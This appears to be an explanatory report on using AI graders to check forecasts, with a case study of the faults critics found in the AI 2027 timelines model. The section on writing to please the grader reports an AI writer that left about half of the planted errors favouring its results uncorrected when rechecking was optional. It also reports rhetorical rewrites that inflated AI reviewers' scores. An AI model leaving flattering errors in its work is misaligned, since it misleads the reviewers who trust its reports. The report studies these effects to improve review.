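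However, models have improved faster at building forecasts than at choosing the assumptions. Lu and colleagues had 24 AI agents build complete financial models, and every agent did better on the mechanics than on financial judgement, with a median gap of 26 points out of 100. The gap for senior analysts was 3.6 points. The best agent, Claude Fable 5, scored 53.4 overall, compared with an average of 43.2 for finance students and 88.3 for senior analysts. Further training on similar tasks improved the agents' valuations but didn't close the gap.

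More recent models show a similar weakness. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, published in October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 68.1 out of 100. It scored 78.9 on gathering evidence but 52.5 on forecasting and modelling. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is now choosing sound assumptions and keeping the quantitative model consistent, rather than finding information.

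Both tests asked the AI to produce forecasts, so neither directly measures how well it can grade them, and recognising a bad assumption may be easier than choosing a good one. The comparison with senior analysts may also exaggerate the gap between them and the AI. Lu and colleagues judged some assumptions by how close they were to professional practice, which favours professionals, and the agents had no internet access and at most 30 minutes per task. Still, questioning a growth rate takes much of the same knowledge as choosing one. For now, it makes sense to have the AI grader collect the evidence and an expert judge the few assumptions that could reverse the conclusion.

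It would help to ask the expert for a plausible range before showing them the grader's opinion, so that a confident explanation doesn't sway them. For the city, the expert would first estimate how fast the number of electric cars is likely to grow, and only then judge whether 25% is too high.

Any model, however capable, will also lack some of what an expert knows, because nobody has written it down where the model can read it. For example, an official in the city's transport department may have heard that the council plans to end its subsidy next year. Without that information, the grader can only flag that someone should check whether the subsidy will continue.

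## Sorting the grader's findings and writing the verdict

The checks described so far can leave a reviewer with a long list of flags. Many may be false alarms even if the grader is good, because most numbers in a careful forecast document are right.

### Why rare faults produce many false alarms

Suppose a document contains 500 numbers and 5 of them are wrong. A grader detects 80% of the wrong numbers and flags 2% of the right ones:

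- real faults flagged: 5 × 0.80 = 4
- false alarms: 495 × 0.02 = 9.9
- precision: 4 ÷ 13.9 = 29%

The reader gets about 14 flags, of which 4 are real. If 50 of the 500 numbers were wrong, the same grader would flag 40 real faults and raise 9 false alarms, so its precision would be 82%. Precision measured on documents with many errors is therefore a poor guide to the grader's precision on a careful forecast.

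Radiologists have this problem with AI proofreaders, since few of their reports contain errors. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's o3 on 1,000 real reports. It flagged 192, and physicians confirmed an error in only about 6% of those. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, 200 reports contained 127 errors, and 64% of the best model's flags were correct. The models and tasks differed, so the frequency of errors probably explains only part of the gap.

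### Requiring a quotation and a recalculation

A reviewer can discard many false alarms automatically by keeping a flag about a number only if a program can find the passage it quotes in the document and a recalculation confirms the discrepancy. If this removes eight of the ten false alarms in the example and keeps all four real flags, precision rises from 29% to 67%.

The filter may also remove a real flag, for instance because the grader paraphrased the passage. Three of the remaining five flags would then be real, so precision would still be 60%, but the detection rate would drop from 80% to 60%. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) warns that a precision figure means little unless the tester also reports how often the filter removes correct findings. The tester can easily measure this with planted errors by counting how many the grader flagged and the filter then removed.

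Kim and colleagues tested a similar filter on radiology reports. A cheap model first removed the irrelevant parts of each report, o3 listed possible errors, and o3 then re-examined each one in a separate request. The number of flagged reports fell from 192 to 88, while the number with confirmed errors stayed about the same (12 before and 14 after). Most of the improvement came from the re-examination. Physicians reviewed only the flagged reports, so the number of errors the system missed is unknown.

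Flags about mathematics need checking most. When Zubeldia and colleagues checked the flags that leading systems raised on unaltered papers, they judged 30% of the mathematics flags false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of flags about general issues. Their own system, Skepthical, checks mathematics with software, and only 3–4% of all its flags were clearly false. That figure may be too low, because they used Skepthical's mathematics module to decide which mathematics flags were false.

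Some recalculations can't raise a false alarm if the grader has read the inputs correctly. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) describes such tests for models that search for the best plan, and suggests treating the tests' findings as a certified tier above the opinions of AI graders. Forecasts allow similar tests. For example, if a city has more electric cars and nothing else changes, its demand for charging can't fall.

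### How many flags people confirm

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) applied a two-step checker to 2,500 published AI papers. GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and miscalculations, then a second GPT-5 request removed false alarms. The checker flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper. The researchers examined all 316 flags in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 (83%).

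That is much better than the 29% in the example, partly because mistakes were common. The researchers confirmed more than four per paper. They also picked papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so the precision may differ in other papers. In a separate test, the checker found 60% of 90 planted errors.

Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case, the conversion lost a square root sign, and the checker reported a mistake that wasn't in the paper. Requiring a quotation wouldn't prevent this, because the quotation would match the faulty text. A person should look at the original page before accepting a flag that depends on a single symbol or decimal point.

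Human reviewers also raise false alarms. In *ReviewScore*, Ryu, Jang and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students examine 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading AI conference. The students found that 15.2% of the weaknesses reviewers listed rested on a false premise, and that the paper already answered 26.4% of the questions they asked. The first figure isn't directly comparable to the 17% of flags that Bianchi and colleagues rejected, because conference reviewers also judge matters such as importance, and a criticism with true premises can still be a poor one.

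Reviewers can't yet trust a language model to do this sorting alone. Eight models reached F1 scores of only 0.4–0.5 when identifying the misinformed points. They agreed with people more when they judged each premise of an argument separately, which suggests a way to check complicated flags. Suppose a grader flags 25% growth for a city as too high because the national rate is 15%. The reviewer can check the first number in the document and the second in national statistics. Judging the unstated premise, that the city can't grow much faster than the country, requires knowledge of the field.

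People may put up with false alarms if they can dismiss them quickly. Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, surveyed authors who had received AI feedback before submitting to two computer science conferences. At one conference 56% of respondents found the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and at the other 65% did, but more than 90% found it helpful. Authors know their own papers well, but a city official reading flags on somebody else's forecast would need much longer to spot the wrong ones.

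### Combining repeated runs

A grader's answers vary, so a reviewer can run it several times and keep either the flags that appear in most runs or every flag that appears at least once. For the document with 500 numbers, three independent runs would give these averages:

| Rule | Real faults flagged (of 5) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| At least two runs of three | 4.5 | 0.6 |
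| At least one run of three | 5.0 | 29.1 |

The majority rule looks better here than it would in practice, because real runs are not independent. In *Can a large language model quality control a health economic model*, single runs found about 80% of the errors. Three runs together found 81% when a majority had to detect an error and 89% when one detection was enough. Independent runs would have found 90% and 99%. The majority rule will also keep a false alarm if the grader misreads the same table in every run.

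Keeping every flag makes sense when a missed fault would do serious damage and a false alarm is quick to dismiss, for example because a program can redo the sum. The majority rule is better when a person has to investigate each flag, or when the flags go to the author without anyone checking them first. A reviewer can also combine the two, keeping every flag about an input that could reverse the conclusion and keeping other flags only if at least two of the three runs raise them.

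Running the grader more times doesn't reliably catch a fault that it rarely finds. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that raises ten flags per run and has a 10% chance of finding the critical error. Ten runs would produce about 100 flags and still have a 35% chance of missing the error. Their tool therefore divides each paper among several reviewing agents, then merges duplicate findings and uses web searches to catch invented references.

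Adding a review by a different model may help more than repeating a review with the same one, as it did in Litvak's test. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that an AI model had written. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a stronger model.

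Agreement between models is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families how pairs of sentences were related, such as whether one followed from the other. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly:

votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation. Nine models count as 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes, and three models as about 1.7. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent models that agreed would almost never have been wrong. The test included many sentences on which people disagree, so models may do better on arithmetic. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the correlation is higher among accurate models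 and among those from the same developer.

It may help more to combine two different methods. *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) tested this on numbers that AI agents had written into scientific papers. People recalculated 122 of the numbers and found 16 errors. A program that recalculated each number from the raw data had caught 14 of these, and a Claude Opus agent that audited the finished papers had caught 12. Together they caught all 16, but they also raised 31 false alarms, compared with 27 for the program alone and 10 for the agent alone. The program missed two errors because its instructions were for calculating a slightly different quantity, while the agent overlooked some numbers and let rounding mistakes pass.

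### Reproduce, measure, then ask

The remaining flags need a person's attention, and the order of the work matters:

1. Reproduce the fault.
2. Measure its effect on the headline result.
3. Ask the author.

To reproduce a fault, the reviewer opens the quoted passages and repeats the calculation without looking at the grader's answer. If the fault doesn't reappear, the reviewer should drop the flag or turn it into a question.

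The second step is to find out how serious the fault is by putting the corrected value into the forecast's formula. Asking the grader would be quicker but less reliable. Of the 263 mistakes that Bianchi and colleagues confirmed, the checker called 76 potentially serious and people called 86 serious, but only 62 were in both groups. Anyone who read only the checker's 76 would have missed 24 of the 86.

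The effects also need recalculating after each correction. For example, the contradiction between the planners' two growth rates affects their conclusion only once the number of cars has been corrected.

Asking the author comes last because authors who receive ten false alarms may ignore the four real faults. The message should include the quotation, the calculation, the effect on the forecast and a specific question. The planners might reply that they left out company cars on purpose because those cars charge at their own depots. If they can show this, 20,000 is the right number, and the fault is that they didn't explain it in the document. Jayaram and colleagues recommend letting authors mark points in an AI-assisted review as invented, so that somebody takes another look.

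This takes time, but not necessarily much. GiveWell's staff spent about 75 minutes on each area in their trial.

### A verdict with three values

Each check should end in one of three verdicts:

- *Fault found*: the reviewer has reproduced the fault and can quote it.
- *No fault found*: the grader had the evidence that the check requires and found nothing wrong.
- *Not checkable from what was supplied*: the grader lacked some evidence, which the verdict names.

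The third verdict can be common. In *Does a completed simulation run mean a usable urban wind result* (2026), an AI system reviewed the results of wind simulations before submission. Of its 57 reviews, 34 required repairs, 9 allowed submission and 14 found too little evidence to decide. Without the third verdict, the system would have had to guess in about a quarter of its reviews.

For the electric-car forecast, suppose the grader had the document and its cited sources but not the planners' spreadsheet. A short report could begin like this:

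> The document does not support the conclusion that a 45 GWh network is large enough. With the register's 24,000 cars, public charging in 2030 comes to 47.5 GWh at the table's growth rate and 42.0 GWh at the summary's. Both figures assume that drivers get 30% of their electricity from public chargers, and the document gives no source for this share.

The individual verdicts would follow:

| Check | Verdict | Evidence |
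|---|---|---|
| All inputs stated | Fault found | The public share is missing; the other figures imply 30% |
| Numbers agree | Fault found | Growth is 22% in the summary and 25% in the table |
| Compound growth | No fault found | 20,000 × 1.25⁵ = 61,035 |
| Sensitivity analysis | Fault found | The document contains no recalculated forecast |
| Cars in 2025 | Fault found | 20,000 in the document, 24,000 in the register |
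| Energy per km | No fault found | The source gives 18 kWh per 100 km |
| Distance per car | Not checkable | The source covers all cars, not just electric ones |
| Public share of 30% | Not checkable | Needs records from charging companies |
| Growth of 25% is reasonable | Not checkable | Needs earlier car counts and figures from similar cities |

To turn this table into a single score, a reviewer would have to decide how to count the last three rows. The document passes 2 of 9 checks if those rows count as failures, 5 of 9 if they count as passes, and 2 of 6 if they are left out. In each case, the planners couldn't tell from the score that they need charging records.

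A score can hide even the faults that the grader has found. Nguyen and Bagci changed five numbers in each of 60 papers to contradict the rest of the paper, and had three Claude models review the altered papers. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points out of 100. For two of the models, the drop was smaller than the usual difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper. Removing the experiments section and every table lowered the score by only about 6 points with the largest model and not at all with the smallest.

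### Writing to please the grader

Authors who know what a grader looks for can satisfy its checks without improving the forecast. Suppose the planners correct the number of cars, choose the 22% growth rate and state the 30% public share, which gives a forecast of 42.0 GWh. They then add a sensitivity analysis with the first two rows of this table and leave out the other two:

| Change | Forecast | In the planners' analysis? |
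|---|---|---|
| Energy per km 5% higher | 44.1 GWh | Yes |
| Distance per car 5% higher | 44.1 GWh | Yes |
| Public share of 33% | 46.2 GWh | No |
| Growth of 25% a year | 47.5 GWh | No |

The document now contains a sensitivity analysis in which every forecast is below 45 GWh. The planners may have chosen those inputs innocently, so the grader should report what is missing without guessing at their motives. To find what is missing, it should calculate the break-even values and decide which inputs to vary before it reads the planners' analysis.

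Presentation alone can also sway AI graders. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, had two models rewrite 120 conference papers in different styles while trying to preserve the content, and had five models review the results. Emphasising favourable comparisons and describing the work as more novel tended to raise scores, while more sophisticated vocabulary made little difference. How a paper framed its evidence changed its chance of receiving at least a weak recommendation to accept by 13 percentage points on average. Telling the reviewers to be strict lowered the scores but didn't consistently reduce the effect of style. The rewriting models could also edit tables and the presentation of results, so some rewrites may have changed the content.

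Pressure to please a grader doesn't always do harm. Nguyen and Bagci had AI writers revise papers for four rounds and keep the versions that an AI reviewer scored highest. Scores from fresh reviews didn't reliably improve, and the share of wrong numbers didn't consistently rise. The AI writers had real data, though, and nobody had asked them to hide anything.

In another experiment, the researchers planted errors that made a paper's results look better and told the AI writer not to weaken the main results. When a program automatically recalculated the numbers after every edit, the writer corrected all the errors. When the writer could choose whether to run the program, it left about half of them uncorrected. A forecasting team could similarly attach a short calculation to each number and rerun all the calculations whenever somebody edits the document.

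To reduce the influence of style, one model can extract the inputs, formulas and ranges into a plain table, and another can judge the table without seeing the prose. When authors submit a revision, the grader should also compare it with the previous version. In a pilot by Nguyen and Bagci, models that saw two versions of a paper side by side preferred the one without planted errors in 88–94% of pairs. For the planners' revision, a comparison would show that they had dropped the 25% growth rate, and the grader could ask why.

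Jayaram and colleagues warn that AI tools can help authors make a weak paper look stronger by removing its obvious problems. If the planners can run the grader as often as they like, a clean result may only mean that they kept editing until the flags disappeared. The reviewer should keep a few checks private and have a person trace one or two important inputs that the grader didn't flag.

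## A published forecast checked: the AI 2027 timelines model

The electric-car document is invented and its calculation fits on one line, but real forecasts are usually more complicated. One of the best documented is the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story, published in April 2025, in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Critics examined the model's text and code, and its authors later reported how much the corrections changed their forecast.

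### How the model works

The model estimates when a leading AI company will have a *superhuman coder*. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defines this as an AI that does the coding tasks of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast as that engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power.

The simpler of their two methods extends a trend found by METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR measures AI's *time horizon*. If an AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour, it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The method calculates how long the time horizon will take to grow from 15 minutes to the length that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's main inputs were:

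| Input | Central estimate | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | None |
| Time horizon needed | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months | 2.5 to 9 months |
| Reduction in each later doubling time, if growth accelerates | 10% | None |
| Extra time to make the AI fast and cheap enough | 4 months | 0.5 to 30 months |
| Lead of unreleased models over public ones | 1.2 months | 0.25 to 6 months |

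Lifland gave a 45% chance that growth would be exponential, meaning every doubling takes the same time. He gave another 45% to *superexponential* growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and 10% to growth that slows down. A program drew random values from the ranges thousands of times and calculated a date from each draw, under the assumption that AI tools would increasingly speed up AI research. The median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027.

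The second method starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR has scored both people and AI. The method estimates when AI will match the best human score, then adds time for skills the benchmark doesn't test. Lifland's median with this method was December 2028.

### Who found the faults

In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist working in their spare time, argued in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models* that the model had little support from theory or data. About six months later, the AI Futures Project replied at length in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, accepting several corrections but rejecting most of the criticisms. The project had offered rewards for useful criticism, and paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson.

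People found these faults, not an AI grader. Sorting the faults by the evidence needed to find them shows which ones a grader could have found, but not whether it would have found them.

There seems to be no published AI review of the timelines model itself. In the nearest case, a user commenting on *Announcing RoastMyPost* described running the web tool on a post that discussed the *AI 2027* story. The fact checker claimed that the user believed the story's fictional company, OpenBrain, was real, and it got one of the story's two endings wrong. The fallacy checker claimed that GPT-5 and Grok 4 didn't exist. These false alarms show that such tools can confuse a scenario with a claim about the world, but they don't show how well a grader would check the model's numbers.

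That test would be hard to run now because a current grader's training data may cover the critique, and the forecast's web page now has notes on several of the mistakes. A tester would at least need the April wording, which is still available in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*.

### Faults visible in the document

A chart on the *AI 2027* website shows the time horizon rising steeply until 2027. According to its caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, but the model uses 10%. This is a simple contradiction between two numbers, but a grader would need both the website and the separate page about the model to find it.

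If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the curve reaches infinity after 45 months with a 10% reduction per doubling and after 30 months with 15%. The authors explained that the chart showed a simplified curve they had drawn, not the model's output. They had raised the percentage to make up for leaving out AI's effect on research, and they didn't disclose any of this on the chart.

The curve didn't match its caption either. As titotal noticed, the doubling from 8 to 16 seconds took roughly a year and a half on the chart, and the next doubling took about a year, a third less. The authors later found a bug in the code that drew the curve. A grader that read several points off the chart could have noticed the mismatch but not its cause.

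Readers can also see that the 10% has no range without checking the code, because the table of inputs gives a range for the first doubling time but a single value for how much shorter each doubling is than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic don't explain why they chose 10% rather than, say, 5%, which would double the time to infinity from 45 to 90 months.

Some of the reasoning could also have been checked without outside evidence. The authors argued in a footnote that companies were releasing models sooner after finishing them, and that this made accelerating growth more likely. The shorter wait actually makes it less likely. Suppose two models come out 24 months apart, but the first waited seven months for release and the second only one. The company finished them 30 months apart, so progress between them was slower than the release dates suggest. The authors now mark their argument as mistaken.

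The page contains smaller slips that titotal's critique doesn't mention. In one place, moving from 10,000 to 20,000 lines of modified code is a "1x scaleup", while the next paragraph correctly has 2x. Another slip is in the estimate of how long AI will need to learn to work without automatic feedback. Lifland multiplied three ranges:

- 1 to 18 months
- a factor of 2 to 10
- a factor of 10% to 50%

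He asked OpenAI's o3-mini for the result and used its answer, 0.8 to 45 months. That answer is probably right, and the 10 at the top of the second factor's range is probably a misprint for 20. The factor comes from a guess that one step covers 5–50% of the way, and the inverse of 5% is 20. If the three ranges are independent and lognormal (the bell-shaped distribution on a logarithmic scale that the model uses for most inputs), a factor of 2 to 20 gives 0.8 to 45 months, while the printed range gives about 0.7 to 27 months. A grader that recalculated only with the printed range would have wrongly marked o3-mini's answer as the error.

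### Why the curve reaches infinity after 45 months

The most striking property of the model follows from two numbers in the table of inputs. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the time needed for *n* doublings is:

Tₙ = 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ⁻¹)

Multiplying both sides by 0.9 gives almost the same sum, moved along by one term:

0.9 × Tₙ = 4.5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9ⁿ)

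Subtracting the second line from the first cancels everything except the first and last terms:

0.1 × Tₙ = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

Tₙ = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so the total time approaches 45 months but never passes it. An unlimited number of doublings fits into less than four years:

| Doublings | Months from the start | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
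| 5 | 18.4 | 8 hours |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | 131 working years |
| 40 | 44.3 | 137 million working years |

With a start date of April 2025, the curve reaches infinity in January 2029, or earlier if AI speeds up research as the model assumes. After that date, the formula does not give a real number. titotal entered 2030 and got a complex number with a negative real part.

The formula for Tₙ does not include the starting time horizon. If AI systems could initially handle only tasks of 15 nanoseconds, they would need about 36 doublings to reach 15 minutes. By the formula, these would take 44 months, and the time horizon would then go from 15 minutes to infinity in the remaining month. A Reddit user tried this starting value in the full simulation, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026.

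The authors accept the mathematics but not the criticism. They think the speed of doubling depends on how capable AI is, so anyone who lowers the starting time horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. If a doubling takes 4.5 months at a time horizon of 15 minutes, it would take more than 16 years at 15 nanoseconds, and getting from there to 15 minutes would take about 160 years. That is a fair answer to the nanosecond example, but it doesn't remove the infinity at 45 months for the starting point they actually used.

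A curve that reaches infinity doesn't necessarily make a model wrong, as titotal also says. The simulation stops using the curve when AI reaches the required time horizon, which is finite. A grader that derives the 45 months should therefore ask the authors whether they intended this result and what supports it.

### A sensitivity test too narrow to matter

For the second method, Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a *logistic curve*, an S-shaped curve that levels off at a ceiling, to past RE-Bench scores. They used it to forecast when AI's score would rise from about 0.6 to 1.5, their estimate for the best human. They assumed a ceiling of around 2.0 and reported that changing it "doesn't change the forecast much", because moving it by 0.25 shifted the date by only about half a year.

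Both ends of that test, 1.75 and 2.25, are above the target of 1.5. With a ceiling of 1.4, as titotal points out, AI would never reach the target. The date also changes much faster as the ceiling gets closer to 1.5. This table compares the time needed to rise from 0.6 to 1.5, assuming the same growth rate for every curve:

| Ceiling | Time needed, compared with a ceiling of 2.0 |
|---|---|
| 2.25 | 12% less |
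| 2.0 | The same |
| 1.75 | 26% more |
| 1.67 | 42% more |
| 1.55 | 98% more |
| 1.5 or lower | Never reaches 1.5 |

The 1.67 comes from the forecast document. It is the average of METR's estimated ceilings for the seven tasks in RE-Bench, but the forecast uses only five of those tasks, so the right average could be different. The 1.67 also lies outside the tested range. A grader could have found this problem without the code by comparing the range with the target and the document's other figures.

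Choosing the ceiling by judgement was reasonable, because when titotal estimated it from the data instead, the fitted curve had almost levelled off already, at a score far below what people had achieved. But the authors were wrong to describe the result as stable after testing only ceilings that couldn't overturn it. In December 2025, they added the words "within this range".

In the end, the ceiling made no direct difference to the forecast. The simulation never used the fitted curve.

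### Faults that took code or data

In the code, titotal found no function that used the RE-Bench data. Each forecaster chose the model's input for when AI would reach a score of 1.5. The fitted curve gave a date between early 2026 and early 2027, while Lifland's range was September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's was August 2025 to November 2026.

The authors replied that the curve had informed these ranges but hadn't determined them, as readers should have seen from the differences between the forecasters. They have a point, because one curve can't give two people different dates. A careful grader could therefore have suspected from the document that the forecasters had adjusted the result, but it would have needed the code to confirm that the simulation contained no fit.

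This part of the critique also contained a false alarm. titotal wrote that the forecasters' chosen dates were missing from the write-up and called this a clear-cut falsehood. The dates were in a table in the RE-Bench section, but titotal had looked at a later summary. After the authors pointed this out, titotal corrected the article and apologised, but still thought the write-up gave the wrong impression. An AI grader that reads a document in pieces can make the same mistake.

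The most consequential fault that titotal exposed concerned how much AI speeds up AI research. In Lifland's median case, the speed-up starts at a factor of 1.1 and reaches 8.5 with a superhuman coder. The program had to fill in the values between them. Halfway there, the two possible calculations give:

- in the code: √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06
- as Lifland intended: 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87

He meant to apply the formula only to the part of the factor above 1, so that a 10% speed-up would grow towards 750%. The code applied it to the whole factor, which made research accelerate too early. Correcting this moved the median date by about nine months.

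Comparing the code with the write-up would probably not have exposed the bug, because the write-up described a rate that "goes up exponentially from the starting rate to the ending rate", and the code did that. Running the model backwards did expose it. For 2022, titotal got a speed-up factor of about 0.6, which would mean AI tools had slowed researchers down, but Jurkovic had estimated in the write-up that the tools made progress on algorithms 3–30% faster.

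A grader could have done a version of this test from the written description. Going back 5% of the way gives 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^−0.05 = 0.99, which is already below 1. But the grader would have had to think of checking the past, and only the author could say what he had intended. Even titotal mistook the programming error for a badly chosen equation.

The chart on the website had two more faults when compared with METR's data. It put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at 30 minutes, but METR had measured 15. The forecast's own table of inputs also had 15 minutes, so a grader could have noticed that the chart and table disagreed and used METR's figures to settle which was right. The chart also left out METR's two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the curve look like a better fit. The forecast's authors told titotal that those time horizons were too short to be meaningful. Leaving out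 points creates no contradiction, so a grader could find the omission only by comparing the chart with METR's data.

### Is faster-than-exponential growth plausible?

Correcting all these faults would not settle whether time horizons grow superexponentially, which has a large effect on the forecast date. Going from a time horizon of 15 minutes to Lifland's 10 working years takes 16.3 doublings. These take 73 months at a constant 4.5 months each, but 37 months if, starting from the same 4.5 months, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

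The authors' best argument rests on the definition of a time horizon, which measures AI against people. An AI that can do everything people can do, however long it takes them, has an infinite time horizon. If such an AI is possible with a finite amount of progress, growth must at some point become faster than exponential, because an exponential curve never reaches infinity. METR's researchers made the same argument.

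They also think long tasks have more in common with one another than short ones do. Someone who can plan a project, divide it up and correct mistakes can reuse those skills, so going from 1,000 years to 2,000 may require less new ability than going from one minute to two. They now believe they should have given superexponential growth more than a 45% chance.

The strongest objection to the model is that neither argument supports its particular curve. METR had only 11 data points, and titotal found that two different accelerating curves fit them about equally well. By 2030, one curve reached an infinite time horizon and the other a time horizon of only a few months. The recent speed-up might also be a one-off gain from new training methods. Long tasks may be harder for language models than AI 2027 assumes, because the models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long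 projects than of short ones.

The authors' argument about infinity is persuasive for AI that surpasses people at everything, but it doesn't show when the acceleration begins. Lifland expected the acceleration to become substantial at time horizons somewhere between weeks and months. Before he knew what his answers implied for the curve, he also estimated how much easier later doublings should be. His estimates implied a reduction of about 7% per doubling between hours and weeks, and 30% between weeks and years. By his own account, the curve is therefore too aggressive at short time horizons. The authors also agree that METR's data are weak evidence either way.

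So the acceleration is plausible, but starting it at 15 minutes was hard to justify. A grader could collect these arguments and calculate the date under each kind of growth. It could not look up the right probability, and someone who knows AI research well could reasonably disagree with both 45% and zero.

### How far the corrections moved the forecast

In May 2025, before titotal's critique came out, Lifland had already revised the model, mostly in response to Peter Johnson. This table combines the main changes to the simpler method with the later bug fix:

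| Change | Effect on Lifland's median date |
|---|---|
| Allowing for diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Fixing the speed-up formula | About 9 months later |
| Letting the acceleration start at longer time horizons | 5 months later |
| Adding uncertainty about software's share of progress | 3 months later |
| Giving the 10% reduction a range | 1 month later |

The effects don't add up exactly, partly because the changes interact. According to the AI Futures Project, all the corrections together moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

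The faults that were easiest to see had little or no effect on the forecast date. The caption, the misplaced point and the unused curve were not part of the simulation. Adding the missing range for the 10%, around the same central value, moved the median by only a month, even though the curve is very sensitive to that number. The largest change came from a better account of how research effort turns into progress, and producing one requires knowledge of the field.

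Whether a shift of 27 months makes the original model bad depends partly on how people used it. The authors had presented 2027 as plausible but not certain, and a 30% chance would still matter to anyone making plans. They also argue that the alternative to an imperfect model is intuition alone. But titotal worried that readers would mistake the charts and code for rigorous research and base life decisions on them. In December 2025, the authors added a disclaimer that the forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

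Critics shouldn't have to do this work in their spare time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend regular independent tests of influential AI forecasting models, with challenges to their core assumptions and open sensitivity analyses. (Their study, from the research organisation RAND, was itself drafted mainly by language models, with people directing and checking the work.)

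At the end of December 2025, the authors replaced the model with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which puts the full automation of coding about three to five years later, largely because it assumes smaller research speed-ups before that point. The new model has no RE-Bench component, and its simulation starts in 2012, so anyone can compare its curves with what has already happened. It uses the same type of superexponential curve, but with a median reduction of 8% per doubling instead of 10%. The team has also published a newer project, *AI 2040*, which the host mentions in the introduction to AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland about the original forecast.
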